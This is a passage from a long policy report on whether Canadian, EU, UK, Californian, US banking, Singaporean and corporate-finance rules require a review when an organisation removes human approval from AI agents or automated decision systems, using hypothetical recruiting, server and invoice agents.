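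An awkward consequence of the scoring is that risk management can move a system near a boundary down a level. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 90 risk points would score 53% and sit at Level III, but the deduction would lower its score to 45% and move it to Level II. Under the 2023 text, it could then decide without a person. Some of the mitigation points are for real safeguards, such as a process for challenging decisions, but up to 10 are for consulting people.

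### When a department takes the officer out

At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires a review when a department removes the officer. It also forbids the removal unless the department obtains an exception or a new assessment puts the system at a lower level.

At Levels I and II, the answer depends on what counts as a change. Departments must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The scope guide gives examples of significant and insignificant changes, but removing human approval is not among them. The significant changes include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use for another service. The insignificant ones include security patches, routine maintenance and a move to another host.

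Letting a system decide alone when it used to advise an officer seems to reopen the assessment, because the guide treats a system as new if a change to its scope or functionality could affect the decision. The published questionnaire would also be wrong, since the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether the automation is full or partial. But a department that thinks of the system as only the software, and the officer as part of the office routine, could conclude in good faith that nothing had changed.

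Canada's immigration department told The Canadian Press that its systems can identify eligible applicants but cannot reject an application or recommend rejection (CTV News, *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*). The manufacturer could do the same by letting its agent invite applicants to interview without human approval, while a recruiter still approves rejections. However, if there are only 20 interview places, the agent effectively rejects everyone else once it has filled them.

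### Do departments comply?

By April 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University had found 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies, while the public register held only 18 impact assessments. These figures do not give a compliance rate. The government replied that many of the tools do not directly affect people or businesses, and some detect whales and other marine mammals in aerial photographs. Redden's list also includes tools from the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive under the agency's own statute.

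Other sources also suggest weak compliance. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be public "and some are". The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department. That department may have more systems in scope, or other departments may be publishing less than they should.

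The government also saw a problem with compliance. One goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance, and the review proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report before a system goes live. Since November 2025, the government has published a register of its AI use, with more than 400 entries according to CDO Magazine's *Canada Launches First Public Registry Tracking Government AI Use* (2025). Outsiders can compare the register with the published assessments, although the register includes early research that needs no assessment.

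Canadian companies have no equivalent duty. The government's proposed AI law for the private sector lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, *Canada Trends and Developments*, 2026).

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies. It restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's top court treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

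The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. When the manufacturer's agent starts rejecting applicants by itself, the company therefore has to qualify for one of the exceptions as well as review the change. Without an exception, the change is unlawful however well the agent performs.

Article 22 does not always require a person to approve decisions in advance. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision, but it can do this after the agent has acted. This protects applicants less than a recruiter's prior approval, because they have to know about the right and ask for it. Later review may still produce better decisions, since a recruiter who reconsiders five disputed rejections has more time for each than one who approves hundreds.

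### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much less certain that a company is safe as long as an employee takes the last step. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent this score to lenders. It argued that it made no decision because the lender chose whether to lend.

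The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have lacked legal protection, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to answer for it.

The judgment matters to companies that buy or sell scores. If the manufacturer's agent came from a vendor that scored each applicant out of 100, and recruiters nearly always rejected anyone below 40, the score could count as the decision even though a recruiter approved every rejection. The case involved two separate organisations, so it does not settle what happens when one company both calculates the score and acts on it. But the reasoning makes it risky to rely on an approval step that rarely changes the result.

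A review board may therefore be wrong to go by the date on which someone removes the approval requirement, because the legal duties could have begun months earlier, when the recruiters stopped disagreeing with the score.

### Reviewing an assessment when the risk changes

Article 35 of the GDPR is the closest EU privacy law comes to a general review trigger. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how the company will address them. An assessment is always required when a company systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This requirement does not include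 the word "solely", so the manufacturer would probably have needed an assessment in the spring, while the recruiter was still approving rejections.

The company must, where necessary, review whether its processing still matches the assessment, and must do so at least when the risk changes. This rule covers the removal of an approval step better than most triggers in corporate policies, because it does not depend on new code, a new vendor or a budget. If the spring assessment listed the recruiter as a safeguard against unfair rejections, and the company then removed the recruiter's approval, it could hardly claim in the autumn that the risk was the same.

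The weakness is that the company itself judges whether the risk has changed. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and consult the regulator beforehand if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. It does not have to submit the assessment to a committee, and a recruitment manager who unticks a box may not think to tell the data protection officer.

### California's test

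California comes closer to making the loss of human involvement enough by itself to trigger legal obligations. Its privacy rules define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules apply when a business uses such technology to make a "significant decision" about a consumer, a term that includes job applicants and employees (Faegre Drinker, 2025). These decisions include those on employment, finance, housing and education.

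Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the definition leaves out decisions with human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Once the manufacturer's recruiter stops doing this, the definition starts to cover the agent, and the company must give applicants a notice, information about how it used the technology and, in some circumstances, a way to opt out or appeal.

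The company must also complete a risk assessment before it begins using the technology for significant decisions. A company that began with meaningful human review would therefore have to assess the risk before removing that review. After a later material change, the company has 45 days to update the assessment. A change is material if it makes a safeguard less effective. The rules do not require an architecture board or any other committee to approve the assessment.

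The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on notice, access and opting out. For activities that began before 2026 and are still running, the first risk assessments are due by the end of 2027.

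Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the agency narrowed the broader definition in earlier drafts after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. The narrower version spares companies paperwork on tools that merely assist people. It also gives them a reason to keep a human reviewer, which is useful only if the reviewer works carefully and isn't there just to provide a signature.

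### Recent changes in the UK and the EU

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If the manufacturer removed the recruiter from decisions about UK applicants, it would usually have to add these safeguards, whereas in the EU it would first need an exception. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on the articles, and EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, commented on the draft in June.

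The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most of those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it, and the company using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Removing the recruiter could qualify if the provider had relied on the recruiter for oversight, and a company that made such a change to a vendor's system would take on the provider's duties. These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but were delayed to 2 December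 2027, a deferral that Gloat's *EU AI Act Compliance for Public-Sector HR* discusses. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

### A reviewer who approves 1,000 decisions a day

Suppose the recruiter stays, but applications increase until she has 1,000 rejections to approve each day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has about 29 seconds for each one. The process still includes the approval step, and the log still shows a human name beside every decision.

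Under the GDPR, that name is not enough. The ICO explained in 2019, when the UK still had the original Article 22, that a decision does not fall outside the article just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in a paper on human oversight. EDPS (2025) defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and contrasts it with a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The recruiter may have the authority and competence but clearly lacks the capacity.

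Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a real example from the EDPS paper. Advisors were allowed to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from doing so.

The result is much the same under California's test, because 29 seconds is too little time to analyse an application together with other relevant information. Canada's directive would cover the system either way. At Levels III and IV, though, the recruiter's click might satisfy the 2023 requirement that a person make the final decision. The 2024 proposals were meant to close that gap by requiring people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

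Some researchers are less confident that the law covers rubber-stamping. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" and argues that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply to it. The regulators' interpretation and the SCHUFA judgment suggest that the GDPR's rules do apply. But a regulator still has to prove that the reviewer's involvement was not meaningful, and Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that neither law adequately addresses the quality of human oversight.

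Companies could measure their own reviewers' performance. In a checklist that followed its paper, the EDPS (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. The override rate alone is ambiguous. If the recruiter reverses two rejections in 1,000, the agent may be very accurate or the recruiter may have stopped reading. The company could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong rejections to the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many the recruiter catches.

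A recruiter can meaningfully review 1,000 applications a day if most of them are simple. If 950 of the applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires, the recruiter can confirm each of those in a few seconds and spend several minutes on each of the other 50. Volume becomes a problem when the cases need judgement and the workload leaves no time for it.

If a company reviews a process only when someone removes an approval step, it will miss this case. When the recruiter's workload rises from 100 decisions a day to 1,000, the process may legally become solely automated even though nobody has changed a setting. To catch this, the company needs a second trigger based on workload, such as a review whenever the average time per decision falls below a minute.

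### A workflow that reconfigures servers

Suppose the manufacturer has another agent that changes the settings on its servers, moving work between machines and restarting failed services. An engineer used to approve each change, but the company has removed that step. A mistake could stop the factory for a day or delete a whole environment, as reportedly happened in Amazon's December outage.

Article 22 does not apply, because the agent makes no decision about a person. California's rules do not apply either, and in a Canadian government department the change would not be an administrative decision. The GDPR still requires the company to protect any personal data on the servers. If the company had carried out an impact assessment that relied on the engineer's approval, it would have to review that assessment. The AI Act could apply if the agent were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure,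 but an ordinary manufacturer's servers are unlikely to qualify.

The next table shows how the main rules apply to four workflows that run without approval. The Canadian column assumes that a federal department runs the workflow.

| Workflow | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects job applicants | Applies | Applies | Apply |
| Refuses grants to companies | Applies | Does not normally apply | Do not apply |
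| Pays invoices from corporate suppliers | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Reconfigures servers | Does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |

Canada's directive covers more in the second row because its clients include businesses. The GDPR and California's rules also require the effect on a person to be serious enough, so they usually won't cover an agent that chooses which advertisement to show somebody or one that refuses a $10 refund.

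These limits make sense for laws about fairness to individuals, but they are a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. An agent that could pay a month's invoices twice overnight falls outside all three, while one that rejects a single job applicant may fall within them.

### Is an architecture review ever compulsory?

The GDPR, California's rules and the AI Act require assessments, safeguards and sometimes human oversight, but not an architecture review as such. Companies decide which internal body, if any, looks at the design. Unlike Singapore's voluntary framework, none of the three names a change in an agent's autonomy as a possible reason for review.

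Canada's government requires architecture boards under a different directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025). The chief information officer of each larger department must chair a board that reviews and approves the architecture of all the department's digital initiatives. Some proposals must then go to a central body, the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The triggers for this second review include emerging technology, certain hosting choices, and spending above a threshold that ranges from $2.5 million to $25 million depending on the department. Removing an officer's approval from an existing system costs almost nothing, so it would not reach the spending threshold, and a department may not regard it as a digital initiative.

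The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft guide, listed the central architecture board's approval as a requirement for every system at Level II or above. The 2023 directive has no such requirement and sends Level III systems to the deputy head instead. That may be the better choice for decisions about benefits or immigration, since a deputy head answers for the whole programme and an architecture board mainly knows about technology. The impact questionnaire still includes a question about whether the project has gone to the board, so assessors will at least notice if it has not.

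The only remaining route to the central board is a request for an exception from the directive, which the department's chief information officer and the responsible assistant deputy minister must approve first. If the directive required an officer to make the final decision in a Level III system, a department that wanted to remove the officer would have to ask the board's architects for an exception. They would review the change only because it broke the directive. At Level II, where the 2023 text does not require an officer, the same change would need no exception.

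## Bank model guidance that leaves out agents

Since April 2026, the official US guidance on model risk management has excluded agents, although the practice seems to offer a ready-made trigger for reviewing them. A large bank may run hundreds of models, which turn data into estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default. A faulty model can lead to thousands of bad loans before anyone notices, so under this practice American banks check their models before use and again when something important changes.

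### How banks check their models

The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand each one's risks. Before a model goes into use, people independent of its developers validate it. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default. The validators ask whether its assumptions and data make sense, for example whether figures from boom years are any use for predicting defaults in a recession. They also compare its predictions with what happened. If 5% of the borrowers default, the bank may have to adjust the model, rebuild it or restrict its use.

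The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set this pattern in April 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for validators with no stake in whether a model passed, a review of each model at least once a year, and validation of material changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency clarified in 2025 that the guidance did not require a full validation every year. Some small banks had apparently thought it did.

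SR 11-7 had an advantage over the spending thresholds that many architecture boards use, because a change that cost nothing could still need validation. But a bank first had to recognise the system as a model and the change as material.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new guidance defines a model more narrowly. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, and excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

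In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of fraud.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Skipping a validation is therefore not an offence in itself, but it could become part of a case against a bank that was running a dangerous model.

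### Change and validation under SR 26-2

The new guidance does not list which changes require validation. The timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how far it changes, and practical limits such as missing data. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation if it restricts the model or monitors it more closely. The agencies are also more relaxed about independence. They judge validation by its rigour instead of where the validators sit in the organisation, although people who challenge a model still need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed.

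The agencies' guidance on model use is more relevant to approval steps. They treat a model as riskier when its output matters more to the bank's decisions, and warn that even an accurate model can be high-risk if the bank misuses it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, they recommend considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls.

Suppose an investigator used to consider a fraud score among other things before freezing an account, and the bank now automatically freezes every account that scores above 90. The formula hasn't changed, but a wrong score now locks a customer out before anyone reviews the score. Under SR 26-2, a validator has good grounds to examine the new use.

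If an agent reads the score and decides whether to freeze the account, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. A validator who traced where the score goes would find the agent and could ask whether a person still approves the freeze. But the guidance does not call for anyone to validate the agent's reasoning, including a decision to ignore the score.

### A gap, or the wrong method for agents?

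Two opinion articles in American Banker interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents by themselves. The agencies have given detailed advice on software that produces estimates but almost none on software that acts. The complaint is strongest for agents that act, because an agent with access to accounts can do harm directly, while a bad estimate does harm only when someone or something relies on it.

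American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, but that banks must govern it anyway. Technical reasons also support this view. An agent that changes a customer's phone number produces no estimate to compare with later events. It may handle identical requests differently, and its vendor may update the underlying model without any action by the bank.

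Much of the method would still work for agents. A bank could take 5,000 old requests with known correct outcomes, run each through the agent several times, and have someone outside the project team count the errors. The bank could not inspect a vendor's AI model the way it inspects its own credit formula, but SR 26-2 already covers vendor models whose code the bank cannot see. The difficulty of validating agents is a better reason to adapt the method than to leave agents out. A careful bank will put its agents through some version of the process anyway, but a bank in a hurry can now cite a footnote to justify skipping it.

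General duties still apply, and examiners have been asking about them. In June, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in routine examinations, including whether banks had "kill switches" (carried by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). The report said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, although they had excluded the newest AI from that framework two months earlier. The unnamed sources may have meant AI of every kind, or examiners may have been applying the principles informally.

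By October, regulators' questions dealt more directly with approval steps. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, lists questions about how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down. A bank that expects these questions has a reason to record why it removed an approval step, though an examiner may not ask until months after the change.

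In April, the agencies also promised a formal request for information to gather comments before deciding whether to do more. The OCC said only that the request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the request as still planned as of 9 July, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

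The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation, and suggests that banks may need room to run pilots before they fully integrate new tools into critical production systems. This concerns putting a tool into production, not removing an approval step later.

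### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework that its examiners may use when reviewing generative AI and agents. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. It suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents for staff. SR 26-2 would exclude the simple agent both because it is an agent and because it is software that follows fixed rules.

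A bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change, with autonomy and reversibility among the factors, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm's summary does not list the removal of human approval as a material change, but it should count as one because it alters two of the three factors the OCC uses for classification.

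The classification has four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that in Tier 4, the lowest, people control the AI and no customer or financial data is exposed. In Tier 1, the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says the OCC attaches no fixed controls to any tier. Moving an agent to a higher tier therefore does not automatically send it to a committee.

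The OCC also suggests that banks write down which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result "appears reasonable". If an agent's approved purpose is to draft changes for an employee to approve, it is outside that purpose as soon as it makes a change itself, even if the change is correct. Mayer Brown goes further than the OCC by recommending that any expansion of an agent's autonomy go through change control.

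The OCC's framework is not compulsory. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, while state-chartered banks answer to other regulators. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI.

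### Singapore's guidelines include agents

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover agents. The guidelines have no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold, but MAS expects less of institutions whose AI exposes them to less risk.

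Institutions should assess the risk of each use, including how much autonomy the system has, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Their inventories should record each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. This is useful for approval steps, because an entry that reads "staff approve every change" becomes false when staff stop doing so. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar approach in the draft MAS published in November 2025, which used an institution's reliance on AI as one of three measures of risk, alongside impact and complexity.

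MAS expects controls that include human oversight and change management, and institutions should review these controls regularly. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions can use their existing governance bodies and need not create an AI committee. An architecture board or risk committee could therefore review the controls, but the bank still has to make sure that changes are submitted to it.

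The guidelines also take effect slowly. MAS expects oversight arrangements, inventories and risk assessments from 7 October 2027, but it expects controls that apply throughout a system's life, including human oversight and change management, only from 7 October 2028. During the year between, a bank could meet the expectations in force by recording that an agent had become riskier, even if it had no process for approving the change that made it riskier.

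MAS hasn't decided what more to ask of agents and plans to consult the industry in 2027. In July 2026, it proposed safeguards under which agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

### From drafting account changes to making them

Suppose a national bank with $80 billion in assets has an agent that reads 2,000 customer requests a day to change contact details. At first, the agent drafts each change and an employee approves it. Later, the bank lets the agent update the accounts itself.

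A wrong phone number is serious because the bank may send login codes to it. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of requests wrong, or ten a day, and employees used to catch eight of them. Removing employee approval raises the number of customers with wrong details from two a day to ten. A validator who tested only the agent would find the same 0.5% error rate before and after the change. To see the difference, the bank has to compare the agent's drafts with the changes employees approved.

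The table shows how the American guidance and framework would treat the change, and how MAS would treat it at a similar bank in Singapore.

| | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greater autonomy raises the risk rating | Not for agents | Yes | Yes, from October 2027 |
| Removing approval leads to a review | Only if the bank's own policy requires it | Probably, as a material change | Probably, through the inventory and risk assessment, then change management from October 2028 |

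The American bank is well above $30 billion, but its size makes no difference because SR 26-2 excludes the agent. SR 11-7 might not have covered the change either. The agent produces updated records, not estimates, so the bank could have argued that the agent was never a model.

In Singapore, the bank has reason to assess the agent properly even at the first stage, when the agent only drafts account changes for an employee to approve. According to The Straits Times, basic policies are enough for uses such as drafting emails, where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. A drafted account change is riskier because a tired employee may approve a wrong one. Assessing the agent at this stage will also give the bank a record of how much it relied on the employee.

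Either bank could keep human approval for phone numbers and let the agent update postal addresses alone, at least until the bank knows the error rate. If the Singapore bank removes all approval in early 2027, none of the guidelines will have taken effect yet. By October, though, it will need an inventory entry that describes the agent as acting alone, and whoever writes that entry can ask who agreed to remove the approval.

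## Financial controls, delegated authority and the board

Any sizeable company has rules about who may spend its money, and it probably wrote them with people in mind. When the invoice agent starts paying without the clerk's approval, the manufacturer has to decide whose authority the agent is using. If the company's shares trade in the US, it must also consider whether removing that approval changes a control that securities law covers.

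### Who approved the payment?

A delegation-of-authority schedule lists who may commit the company, and up to what amount. The board keeps the largest decisions and delegates the rest to the chief executive, who delegates authority over smaller amounts to the staff below. At the manufacturer, a clerk might approve payments of up to $5,000, a finance manager up to $50,000 and the finance director up to $1 million.

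Universities often publish similar policies, and some are clearly written for human approvers. The University of Richmond's *Delegation of Approval Authority and Processing Responsibilities* (2024) defines an approver as an employee whose role includes reviewing and authorising transactions. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Delegation of Financial Signing Authority Policy* defines an employee as someone paid through the university's payroll. If the manufacturer's schedule used definitions like these, the agent could not be an approver, and someone else would have to approve any payment it released.

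The finance team could reply that the approval came earlier. When a purchasing manager ordered 500 valves at an agreed price, the manager committed the company to pay for them, and the agent is only carrying out that commitment. Even organisations with strict rules don't always require approval at the moment of payment. Stanford University requires approval for most transactions but lets some internal charges, such as those for phones and computer support, go through without local approval at the time. The argument works well for an invoice that matches its order exactly, but it is weaker if the agent had to guess which order the invoice belonged to, and it fails if there was no order.

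Alternatively, the team could treat the cleared approval box as a single approval of every future payment. Somebody must then have had the authority to give that approval, and the administrator who cleared the box may have had none. A finance manager with a $50,000 limit could approve any one of the agent's small payments, but together those payments may come to millions of dollars a month. If the schedule limits only single payments, it is unclear whether the manager's limit should be compared with each payment or with the monthly total.

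The manufacturer could remove the doubt by adding a line to the schedule that lets the agent release payments under the finance director's authority. The line might limit payments to $5,000 each and $500,000 a day, and allow them only to existing suppliers and only against a matching order. The director would then answer for the payments, and anyone who wanted to raise either limit would have to get the schedule amended.

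### Separation of duties

Companies divide the steps of a transaction among several people so that nobody can both make a false payment and hide it. If a clerk no longer has to approve an automated agent's payments, the agent both prepares and releases them. A fixed rule at the bank, such as a block on payments to anyone outside the supplier list, restores some of this separation because the agent can't change the rule.

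The person who configures an agent can be a bigger risk than the agent itself. Someone who can both turn off the approval requirement and add suppliers could invent a supplier and let the agent pay it. COSO, which is sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, publishes the main framework that companies use to design and assess their internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output.

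Duties that should stay separate can also combine across systems that each look sound. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe an unnamed technology company whose agents closed sales, recorded revenue, bought outside services and updated commissions on four different platforms. No agent had conflicting permissions, and the agents passed every access review. But nobody looked at the economics of a whole deal. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the profit margin. The case may be a composite, and both authors work for PwC, which sells advice on such problems. Still, a company could plausibly lose money this way when reviewers check each system by itself.

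### The quarterly duty to disclose changes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires companies that report to the SEC to assess their internal control over financial reporting, the processes that give reasonable assurance that their accounts are reliable. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing these controls, includes in its definition assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. A vague delegation schedule can therefore become a Sarbanes-Oxley problem, because the company will struggle to show that the agent's payments were authorised if nobody can say who authorised them.

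Item 308 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which FindLaw reproduces, requires managers to report once a year whether the company's financial controls are effective. They cannot call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. At larger companies, the outside auditor gives a separate opinion.

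Item 308(c) requires a company to disclose any change in the past quarter that "has materially affected, or is reasonably likely to materially affect" its internal control over financial reporting. A related rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires managers, including the chief executive and finance chief, to evaluate such changes every quarter. Staff answers in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) explain that improvements count too, and give a new information system as an example.

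Like the GDPR's rule on reviewing impact assessments, this trigger does not depend on cost or new software. But the managers review the quarter after it has ended, and the rule requires them to inform investors, not to get permission. If the manufacturer unchecked its approval box in September, it would publish any disclosure in November.

The company would probably publish nothing about the change. SEC staff judge materiality by the change's effect on the controls and by a test from Supreme Court cases, roughly whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Few investors care who approves a $2,500 invoice. Managers also can't evaluate a change they don't know about, and the finance team may not have thought of the box as a control.

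The duty may soon apply less often. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), the new form would require the same narrative disclosures as the quarterly one but cover six months. A company whose financial year starts in January currently has until mid-May to disclose a material change made that month. Under the proposal, it would have until mid-August.

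Another proposal would require the auditor's separate opinion only for companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports that about 1,596 more companies would become exempt. The manufacturer, with supplier bills of around $120 million a year, could well be one of them, though its managers would still have to assess the controls. Some commenters submitted research that found no detectable decline in reporting quality after earlier exemptions for companies with low revenue, but the researchers cautioned against extending that result. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules in early 2027.

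### When software replaces a manual control

Unticking the approval box removes the clerk's check without automating it. To automate the check, the manufacturer would need software, separate from the agent, that compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record and blocks payment if they don't match.

Auditors would generally welcome that software. AS 2201 treats an automated control as lower-risk than one that depends on a person, if the company properly controls access to its systems and changes to its programs. Auditors can also use "benchmarking", which means testing an automated control once and relying on that result in later years if they can confirm that the control hasn't changed.

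Benchmarking works for a fixed matching rule but poorly for an agent's judgement. The standard recommends it for stable controls that auditors can trace to a defined program, and an agent's judgement is neither stable nor traceable in that way. The standard, which dates from 2007, has auditors test whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. An auditor could test an agent's competence on old invoices, but would have to consult the delegation schedule to establish its authority.

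The date of the change affects what the auditor examines. The opinion on controls covers them as they stand at year-end, so if a new control has been working long enough to test, the auditor doesn't need to test the one it replaced for that opinion. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the clerk's approval in September and its year ends in December. The auditor may test three months of the new arrangement and never find out how many bad payments the clerk used to stop.

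If the auditor tested the clerk's approval in June, the standard calls for a year-end update that considers any significant changes since then. Where the risk seems low, the auditor may do this just by asking the company's staff. A change will then come up only if the person who answers remembers it and thinks it matters.

An auditor may also accept an arrangement that protects the accounts but not the money. If the clerk spots a duplicate payment in the next morning's list, the company can correct its books long before it publishes them, but the cash may still be gone. In COSO's example of a later check that protected the accounts, an AI process failed to record monthly expenses after a supplier switched to quarterly bills, and the accounting team found the omission when it compared that month's figures with what it expected.

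### COSO's advice on changing a threshold

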